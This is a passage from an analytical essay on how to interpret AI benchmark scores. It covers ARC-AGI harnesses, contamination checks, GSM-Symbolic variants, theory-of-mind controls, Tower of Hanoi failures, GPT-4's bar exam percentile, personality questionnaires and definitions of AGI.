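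Other researchers have built this way of working into the harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% with the official one. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher effort and kept the better result. They could use only the public games because, according to *Schema* (2026), their paper on the harness, the other sets are not available for general academic use.

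*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the hard part is seeing what the grid depicts, not planning. Its agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, and on a typical cleared level it used 77% as many actions as a human. ARC Prize noticed the same all-or-nothing pattern in leading models, which play efficiently once they understand a game. ARC Prize had ruled out perception as a bottleneck because Opus 4.6 did so well on one game with the Duke harness, but that inference is weak if the harness helped the model interpret the grid.

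### Bought skill or acquired skill

The sharp drop in scores on newer versions of ARC-AGI is weak evidence that the first version failed to measure general intelligence. Critics might cite the o3 of April 2025, which solved about half of ARC-AGI-1 and almost none of ARC-AGI-2, though both use the same grids and the same core knowledge. But people also need ten times as long for the newer puzzles, and failing a harder test does not mean a model lacks the skills it showed on an easier one. The drop on ARC-AGI-3 is even weaker evidence, because the harness caused part of it.

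The redesigns reveal little about whether the old tests were bad measures or models really learned what they tested. ARC Prize says that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence, so each new version targets whatever models can't yet do, and ARC Prize will keep replacing tests in either case. The series has also kept its name while its tests have shifted from inferring a rule to exploring a game, and they will soon shift to invention.

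A more serious worry is that models have already practised on similar puzzles. ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stands for. The model still matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, such as green for 3. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It believes that developers, on purpose or not, have trained models on enough similar puzzles to weaken both early versions as tests of novelty. A model can generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results millions of times over, which builds skill through the kind of practice that Chollet set out to prevent.

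Under the rules François Chollet set out in 2019, systems with much more prior knowledge than the test assumes should not take it, which would exclude every large language model. The efficiency score in ARC-AGI-3 counts experience within a game but ignores everything before it. A score of 99.9% therefore does not measure intelligence as Chollet defined it, because his formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, and most of that total is unknown.

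Astra's result is still good evidence of a real skill. Astra could not simply have memorized the solutions, because the organizers keep the games unpublished and design them to be unlike the public ones. ARC Prize doesn't say whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. If it did, the practice carried over to new mechanics, as we would expect of a skill. I think the best models have learned to work out the rules and goals of small, predictable games at least as efficiently as most people. ARC scores can't show whether they can do the same in other kinds of unfamiliar settings.

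A developer could separate the two explanations by training two copies of a model, one with ARC-like puzzles and games in its training data and one without, and testing both on the private games and on unfamiliar tasks of other kinds. If the extra data raised only the ARC score, the gain would reflect practice rather than broader ability. If the copy without such data did nearly as well on the private games, practice can't be the main explanation. OpenAI and ARC Prize could have begun this in 2024 by testing a version of o3 trained without ARC data.

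*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes a test that outsiders can run with fewer resources. The tester varies a puzzle in controlled ways, some of which preserve its underlying structure and some of which change it. In the puzzle with the red bar, a tester might swap the colours throughout, which should make no difference, or let the bar stop one cell short of the square, which should change the answer. A model that has learned the rule will adjust only to the second change.

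If models start out near zero on ARC-AGI-4, their scores will be weaker evidence about general skill, because they will partly reflect the designers' search for tasks that current models can't do, as with Humanity's Last Exam. High scores on the first day, from models that developers had finished training before anyone outside the foundation saw the format, would be much stronger evidence that the skill is general.

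## Ruling out other explanations for a score

Swapping the colours in an ARC puzzle, to see whether a model has learned the rule, is one use of a general method. Many things besides the intended skill can push a score up or down, so a tester who wants to draw a conclusion about the skill has to rule them out:

1. List what else could have produced the score.
2. For each rival explanation, find a change to the test that would move the score if that explanation were right and leave it alone if it were wrong.
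3. Write down the expected result, make that one change, and run both versions on the same model in the same harness.
4. Make a change that should not matter under any explanation, such as a paraphrase, to see how much the score moves anyway.

Suppose a model solves 90% of 200 word problems. It may have seen them in training, or it may be choosing an operation from cue words such as "altogether" and "left". The tester writes one version with new numbers of the same size, and another in which "left" appears in problems that call for addition. If the model scores 88% with the new numbers and 55% with the misleading words, it is probably relying on cue words rather than memory. If the tester had made both changes in a single version, she couldn't tell which one lowered the score.

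The usual alternative explanations for a high score are contamination, surface cues and an answer format that rewards guessing. For a low score, they are unclear instructions, output limits, missing tools and the length of the task.

### Looking for contamination

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their tests and found only one, in a few unrelated documents. This is good evidence about OLMo, whose training data is public, but much weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because its developers do not publish what it was trained on. Such a search also misses paraphrases and translations.

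Testers can instead compare scores on old and new items, provided they know that the new ones are no harder. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reports that models did worse on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. The human results suggest that the 2025 contest was no harder, so contamination of the 2024 problems is a plausible reason for the models' lower scores in 2025.

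New test items do not stay new for long. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn of "training away", in which a company keeps updating a closed model on the novel items that testers send it. The model then looks more sophisticated, although it computes its answers the same way as before.

A model can do better on a new problem because of what it already knows. In a linguistics olympiad, contestants work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few examples, which is easier for a model that has read a grammar book on that language. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) therefore gave nine models four-option questions about the languages in that year's problems, and all nine scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Models that answered more of these questions correctly also tended to solve more of the olympiad problems,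 but with only nine models, the correlation of 0.38 could easily be due to chance. The organizers also removed each language's name from the problems and measured how the scores changed.

Researchers can be sure what data a model was trained on if they train it themselves. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that disputes about leading models are hard to settle because their training data are opaque. However, a result from a tiny model may not hold for a large one.

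None of these checks can show that a model lacks the skill. A model that has seen the test items may still have the skill, just as a student who has seen the exam paper may also know the subject. If the items are contaminated, a high score is uninformative and the tester needs other items.

### Arithmetic with new names, numbers and clauses

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the method to GSM8K, the set of school word problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates, with slots for names and numbers and conditions that keep the answers sensible. From each template they generated 50 versions, which gave 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. They also made versions with extra steps, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing. They ran 25 models, including these four:

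| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time probably could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. The three kinds of change support this conclusion to very different degrees.

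Changing the names and numbers lowered scores only slightly. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the scores on the 50 parallel versions, which hints at contamination. Scores stayed close to the original when only the names changed and dropped more when the numbers changed, as we would expect if models had memorized some answers, since a memorized answer is still correct under new names. But the new numbers were also slightly longer, with more three-digit answers, which may have made the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that two of the models, when tested separately, could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. They also concede that the drops are not statistically significant if the original questions are treated as a sample too, as critics do. And because every model answered the same 100 original questions, a slightly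 easy set would have made most of them look contaminated.

The paper also emphasizes the spread in scores between parallel tests. Gemma 2 9B's best score was over 12 points above its worst, but chance alone could produce that gap. On tests of 100 questions, a model with a 79% chance of answering each question correctly would have a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 points, and the paper reports a standard deviation of 3. The spread does show that a model can solve one version of a problem and fail another. Mirzadeh and colleagues would not expect this of a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they did not test any pupils.

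Extra clauses lowered scores more. One template asks the price of a 60-minute phone call. At $0.60 a minute, the answer is $36. If the rate falls to $0.50 after 10 minutes, it is $31. If the rate falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, it is $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 makes it $18. Over these four levels, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 84% to 79%, 68% and 42%. The proportional drop grew with each added clause, so a fixed risk of error per clause does not explain the fall, though the later clauses may be harder. OpenAI's o1-preview, the newest model in the study, stayed between 93% and 95% throughout, so Gemma's limitation here does not apply to language models in general.

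The irrelevant clauses lowered the score of every model that had been doing well. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. To test whether unclear instructions caused the errors, the study put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt. Several strong models did no better, although some weak ones improved a lot.

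However, some of these items are ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The answer key ignores the donation, but a person might reasonably assume that it affects the answer. Without human scores on these items, we can't tell how much of the drop came from failures to reason rather than reasonable readings of strange questions.

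Models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved an open research problem, as Quanta Magazine recounts. These successes do not test whether irrelevant clauses mislead models, so that weakness could persist. But they are very hard to reconcile with the broad conclusion that language models only repeat reasoning steps they have seen.

### Stories about false beliefs

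"Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and know. Psychologists test children for it with stories about false beliefs. In one, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn. Sam reads the label but can't see inside. To predict that Sam expects chocolate, a child has to distinguish Sam's belief from what the child knows to be true.

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested several OpenAI models on 40 theory-of-mind tasks. The 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, comparable to a child of three and a half, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, comparable to a six-year-old. GPT-3.5 solved more.

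Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of the stories and changed each in four ways. Most of the changes removed the reason for the false belief. GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate:

- when the bag was transparent (95% probability)
- when Sam could not read (98%)
- when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn (97%)
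- when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%).

In the other story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 predicted that even Mark would think the cat was in the basket. The model seems to have followed a surface cue, something like "in stories of this kind, name the place where the object isn't".

An early version of Ullman's paper had the problem that the fourth step of the procedure is meant to catch. It reported that, with the transparent bag, the model also got a second question wrong, about which snack Sam loves eating. The wrong answer apparently came from a stray double space before one sentence. With a single space the model favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%, and with two it favoured chocolate by 53% to 39%. A tester who had not varied the spacing would have counted this as another failure to understand that Sam can see the popcorn.

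Kosinski responded by building such alterations into the test. The revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, uses 40 tasks. Each has one false-belief story, three controls in which the character knows the truth, and a reversed copy of all four with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each story comes with one question about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 questions correctly, and guessing at random between two words would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of doing so. On the revised test, GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%.

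All-or-nothing scoring rules out lucky guesses, but it also magnifies small differences in accuracy. If errors were independent, a model that answered 90% of single questions correctly would solve about 20% of the tasks, and one that answered 98% correctly would solve about 75%. GPT-3.5 may therefore have answered most questions correctly, or it may have failed the same control every time, as Ullman's results suggest. Only the scores for each kind of story would show which happened.

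Ullman was right about GPT-3.5. The stricter test shows that GPT-4 was not relying on the same cue, but it does not rule out every other cue. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4 passed a test using a standard story about what one person thinks another believes, but sometimes failed reworded versions. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for controls for other explanations, such as associative learning, as in animal research, where researchers build a convincing case over many experiments.

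A larger study, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared models with 1,907 people on several kinds of test and found that some scores overstated a model's ability while others understated it. One test involved faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realizing it. Meta's LLaMA2 outperformed people, but its lead proved illusory when the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know the remark was hurtful. The model may have tended to assume that characters don't know things, which is always correct in a faux pas. GPT-4 did badly on the same test, but follow-up questions showed that it could make the inference and was too cautious to commit to an answer.

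A model that passes every control may still compute its answers differently from people. Hu and colleagues separate the question of whether a model gives the same answers as people from the question of whether it computes them in the same way, which researchers often merge. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test for self-recognition, but we learn nothing from this about self-recognition in robots or in people.

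*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines the computation inside two open models. It found components that track a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. The same components responded to stories about outdated photographs, in which nobody believes anything false. So part of the success on false-belief stories comes from a more general ability to keep track of what is out of date. That ability may be all a model needs to predict where Sam will look. The photograph stories provide the control that was missing for the claim that a model has a special faculty for understanding minds. The paper leaves open whether the models also do something specific to beliefs.

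### Rules for invented languages

Zimmerman and colleagues tested the strong form of the "stochastic parrot" hypothesis, which holds that language models only reuse superficial patterns of text, by designing tasks in which surface patterns point to the wrong answer. They described invented languages in plain English, gave no example outputs, and collected 50 responses per rule from GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3-32B. They ran Qwen3-32B both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All of these models are far behind the leading models of late 2026.

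One set of tasks tests whether a model merely echoes its prompt. The prompt lists letter pairs that are rare in English. In one condition, the model has to ignore the pairs and write an ordinary story. In another, it has to write the story in a new language built from them. GPT-4o's median share of rare pairs was 0.2% in the first condition and 57% in the second, so seeing the pairs was not enough to make it use them. Llama-3, which was not trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference.

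The translation tasks are much harder. In one, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the source language and the future tense in the target, so copying it gives the wrong meaning. In another, the answer is mostly digits and punctuation and shares no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a match with the answer key, Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 on this task, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 had 0. Qwen sometimes produced a perfect translation.

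Several of these models do well on reasoning benchmarks. Qwen3-32B scores 81.4% on the 2024 AIME problems, and OLMo-2 scores 87.6% on GSM8K. Zimmerman and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for the contrast is that at least some benchmarks lack construct validity.

The low scores are weak evidence that the models lack the skill being tested. One translation task imposes about 15 rules at once and the other about 17, and a model that follows each of 17 rules 95% of the time, independently, will follow all of them only 42% of the time. The models also had a limit of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments they read and write), which a reasoning model can use up before it starts its answer. A tester could check both explanations by cutting the number of rules and raising the limit.

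The successes are more informative. Once the tester has excluded copying and contamination, even a handful of perfect translations shows that a model can act on the meaning of a new rule, which contradicts the strong parrot hypothesis. Zimmerman and colleagues call this abstraction rather than reasoning.

### The Tower of Hanoi and "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known failure that is open to doubt comes from Shojaee and colleagues, who reported that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles become complex enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size. They ran each model 25 times at each size and used a program to check every move.

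In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models solved it almost every time with five disks, but almost never with eight or nine. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with a rival's agent unless their own agent is present. Models mostly failed this puzzle with only three pairs.

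Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the test's design. Some of the objections were clearly right. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet models scored zero for not solving it. The longest Hanoi solutions did not fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens a move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped both sets of cases. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models cut their answers short to avoid excessive length. This can explain incomplete lists of moves, but Shojaee and colleagues also recorded wrong moves, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

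The length of a solution can lower a model's score even when the model has plenty of room to write it out. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right independently with probability p, its chance of a perfect solution is p^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99.9% per move | At 98.2% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
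| 5 | 31 | 97% | 57% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 10% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 1% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | under 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | under 0.1% |

A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves will almost always fail the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, which takes at least 4,095 moves, even though it can plainly work out the right moves. A score of zero at that size is therefore weak evidence about whether the model understands the puzzle.

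This doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the same model should still succeed 77% of the time. An error rate of about 1.8% per move would cause near-total failure there, but it would also make 43% of the five-disk attempts fail, and nearly all of those succeeded. No constant error rate fits both results, so the models must have made more errors per move as the puzzle grew. The position of the first mistake also supports this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12.

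River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would fail about one attempt in a hundred because of length. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, which would mean that models fail because the puzzle is unfamiliar. Lawsen points instead to the number of choices at each step. A Tower of Hanoi solver can follow a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search.

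Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random word choices were causing the errors by setting DeepSeek-R1 to always choose its most probable word. Its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks, where it solved 18% of the puzzles with some randomness. This rules out random errors as the main cause, but not systematic ones. When they put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, so the difficulty lay largely in carrying out the steps rather than discovering them. It remains unclear why the models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, leaving most of their allowed length unused.

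Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are common in training data, so writing one proves little. Each side has a real alternative explanation for the other's result. A model that writes the program can state the method, perhaps from memory, while listing the moves tests whether it can apply the method hundreds of times without help.

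The evidence supports the claim that models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in plain text and failed some short planning puzzles, but not that they faced "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* still cited the study in August 2026 as evidence about "current frontier models", which by then were several generations newer. A claim about those newer models would require running the puzzles again on them.

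### Competence and performance

A model may have a skill but score low because the test also demands something else. In the terms Melanie Mitchell applies to AI, the low score then reflects the model's performance and not its competence. Similarly, a person can lose track of a very long sentence and still know English grammar.

To find out whether a low score reflects a missing skill, a tester can reduce the task's other demands while keeping the demand on the skill. Pen and paper help with long multiplication only if the person knows the method, so if the score rises with paper, the earlier failure was one of performance. A calculator wouldn't work for this test because it also supplies the skill. The ARC-AGI-3 harness that let models keep their reasoning between moves was like paper. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is more like paper if the tester wants to measure planning, but more like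 a calculator if the tester wants to measure careful execution.

Ullman argues that a telling failure should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't report 99% success at multiplication, because it has probably memorized a table. Averages can mislead in this way, but many people who can multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. The machine could have memorized a table, or it could be using a correct method with too little working memory. Testing it on two-digit problems, or on the same problem with space to write down each step, would distinguish between these explanations.

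One failure should count for less if a competent solver would often fail too. Suppose a model with the skill fails any given variant 10% of the time, and a model without it fails 80% of the time. One failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks the skill by eight. But if the model also passes three other variants, the four results together favour the skill by about 11 to 1. This assumes that the variants are independent. Ullman's four versions of the popcorn story all mention a misleading label, so four failures on them may reflect a single weakness.

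Claiming that a model has a skill despite failing a test can also become an excuse that no result could refute. Anyone who blames the failure on memory, length or wording should say which change will make the model succeed, and then test that change. If the model still fails after the tester has removed each obstacle in turn, the simplest explanation is that it lacks the skill.

### Rival explanations and how to check them

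| Rival explanation | Check | Sign that it applies |
|---|---|---|
| **For a high score** | | |
| Contamination | Search the training data, and write new items that people find equally hard | The model does worse on the new items and people do not |
| Surface cue | Change the fact that decides the answer and leave the cue in place | The model's answer stays the same when it should change |
| Habitual answer | Add reversed items, where the opposite answer is right | The model does well on one set and badly on the other |
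| Answer format | Remove the options and ask for an open answer | The score falls by more than the loss of lucky guesses can explain |
| A more general ability | Build a matched task without the construct, such as outdated photographs for false beliefs | The model succeeds and fails on both tasks together |
| **For a low score** | | |
| Unclear instructions | Reword the question, add solved examples, and give the items to people | The score rises, or people give the same "wrong" answers |
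| Faulty items | Solve every item before using it | Some items have no solution or more than one defensible answer |
| Output limit | Count the tokens a full answer needs, and raise the limit | Answers are correct up to the point where they stop |
| Missing tools or memory | Supply an aid that is useless without the skill | The score rises with the aid |
| Sheer length | Test shorter versions, and compare the scores with p^T for T steps | One error rate per step fits the scores at every length |
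| Excessive caution | Ask which answer is more likely instead of asking for a firm conclusion | The model picks the right answer when it does not have to commit itself |

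## Using human exams and comparisons with people

A score means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the items are, even if it has passed every check for contamination and faulty items. Exams written for people seem to solve this problem. The items already exist, thousands of people have taken them, and most readers have some idea of what it means to pass a bar exam. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 listed the model's results on American tests such as the SAT and GRE beside the scores of human candidates, and the reports on Llama 3 and Claude 3 had similar tables.

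### What an exam assumes about the person taking it

An exam tests a few abilities, and examiners use the results to predict many others. The bar exam doesn't test whether a candidate can interview a client or notice a missing clause in a contract. It is still useful because people who know enough law to pass can usually learn to do these things too. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up. The bar exam doesn't test for this because human candidates rarely invent cases.

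Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. They argue that before anyone reads a model's score as a human trait, researchers must check for measurement invariance, which means that a score reflects the same thing in two populations. Formally,

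F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the true level of the trait, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The condition means that two test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics test in difficult English fails this condition because people still learning the language will score lower than native speakers with the same mathematical ability.

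Researchers usually check the condition item by item, with the model

X = α + λξ + ε

The loading λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait ξ, α is the average answer when ξ = 0, and ε is noise. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that researchers can't interpret comparisons between groups until they have shown "scalar invariance", which requires both λ and α to match across the groups.

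Intelligence tests show how α can differ. Many include repeating a list of digits backwards, which is hard for people because they have to hold the digits in mind. A language model can look back at the list in its prompt, so it may do this perfectly even if it is poor at other tasks that use working memory. An IQ score is also a rank among people of the same age, with 130 meaning that someone did better than about 98% of them. Converting a model's answers to an IQ shows how few people do as well on those items, but it doesn't show that the model has the other abilities that usually go with that score.

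### Personality tests

Personality questionnaires make invariance easier to check, because many of them ask about each trait in both directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, they separated the trait from the respondent's general tendency to agree or disagree:

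trait = 3 + (average on forward items − average on reversed items) / 2

bias = (average on forward items + average on reversed items) / 2 − 3

Someone who averages 4 on the "worry" items and 2 on the "cool" items has a trait score of 4 and no bias. Someone who averages 4 on both has a middling trait score of 3 and a bias of 1, and seems to agree with items regardless of their content.

For neuroticism, people's averages on the two sets correlated at −0.82, as expected if a trait drove the answers, while the models' averages correlated at +0.68. Across five traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the differences between models to bias, compared with 9% to 16% in people. They also gave the models tests of risk-taking. On tests with few or no reversed items, which looked the most reliable, the models' answers were consistent enough for psychologists to infer a real trait, but on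 balanced tests the consistency fell to about zero.

Most of the 56 models were fairly small open ones. The ten commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4, had about half as much bias on average, though still more than people. The percentages also describe differences between models, so if developers had trained every model to have the same mild manner, bias would account for most of the remaining differences even if each model's manner was stable. The study is therefore strong evidence against using these questionnaires to tell models apart, but it doesn't show that models lack stable dispositions, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that.

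In an example from Sühr and colleagues, the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. The trait explains 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because 100 runs of one model are more like one person taking the test 100 times than like 100 people. A person with a very stable personality would also fail to show the usual pattern, since her personality wouldn't change from one test to the next. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, and report that having GPT-4 play different characters didn't produce invariance either.

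A "human-like" average score proves little. In one sample, people's average scores on the five traits were between 2.89 and 3.66. A model that gives the same answer to every item on a balanced questionnaire will score exactly 3, which falls within that range.

### The GPT-4 bar exam claim

A model can't score well on an exam with right answers by agreeing with everything, but comparing its score with people's scores can still mislead. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. It scored 298 out of 400, with 158 for multiple-choice questions and 140 for essays. The most common pass mark is 270.

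Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could find no source for the percentile in OpenAI's report. The exam's organizers don't publish percentiles, so people estimate them from other data. The figure matches a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. Martínez compared GPT-4 with other groups as well:

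| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February figure compares GPT-4 with a group of mostly people who had failed before. July is the main sitting, although about 23% of July candidates nationally are also retaking the exam. Among first-time July candidates, GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile. The last row compares GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers, which is probably what many readers thought "top 10%" meant.

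The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-timers, so it beat 31 of the 69 in every hundred who passed, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract says 48%, but the results tables say 45%.) The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

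The prompt mattered about as much as the comparison group. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice section, the model got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original result. A bare prompt lowered this to 70.9%, and a prompt with worked examples raised it to 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, those two scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

The essay score is the least certain part. The graders were lawyers, but they didn't report using the official marking guide or being trained to grade this exam. They compared GPT-4's essays with Maryland sample answers whose marks are unknown, and at first they did not grade blind.

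OpenAI's percentile was too high, but GPT-4 didn't do badly. It passed by 28 points and ranked near the middle of newly qualified lawyers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had been at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. Even a more accurate percentile wouldn't show whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. Its results on the two halves of the exam also differed widely, which suggests that the total may not predict the same things for GPT-4 as for a person.

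### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

Testers can replace a single exam with a much broader set of tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. The list has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score and divided into narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, is split into 4% for induction, 2% each for deduction and theory of mind, and 1% each for planning and adapting to feedback.

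The definition specifies tasks and gives examples, but it has no fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available, so two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues published these scores:

| Area (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
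| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The website by Hendrycks and colleagues uses the same two models as examples, and neither score is much evidence about the models of late 2026. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

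Critics object to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage gets the same nine points as one that scores 90% on knowledge and zero on speed, although the first can't retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that equal weights favour breadth, that other weights could be reasonable, and that evaluators should report all ten scores. Doubling the weight of memory storage would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 51%. No weighting could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, which did at least as well in every area.

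*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. This is a fair criticism of totals below 100%, but it doesn't affect the definition of AGI, since a system needs full marks in all ten areas to reach 100%.

The human origin of the list is both a strength and a weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory predates the dispute about AGI, so nobody chose its areas to suit a particular system, but people did choose the weights and how to adapt the tests. They also chose what to leave out. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one list of the theory's broad abilities has 16 entries, and the definition omits six that are mostly physical or sensory.

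Sühr and colleagues' argument also gives reason to doubt that abilities that are correlated in people are correlated in models. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text but only 1 point out of 4 with images. However, the definition doesn't require measurement invariance if we read it as a checklist of things an educated adult can do, unless someone uses a high score in one area to predict performance on tasks outside the checklist.

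Researchers also disagree about whether to count a model's tools as part of its ability. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long prompts as workarounds that hide a model's poor memory. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal with its own list of ten faculties, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledge that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Under their rules, a system that keeps notes between conversations could do much better on memory.

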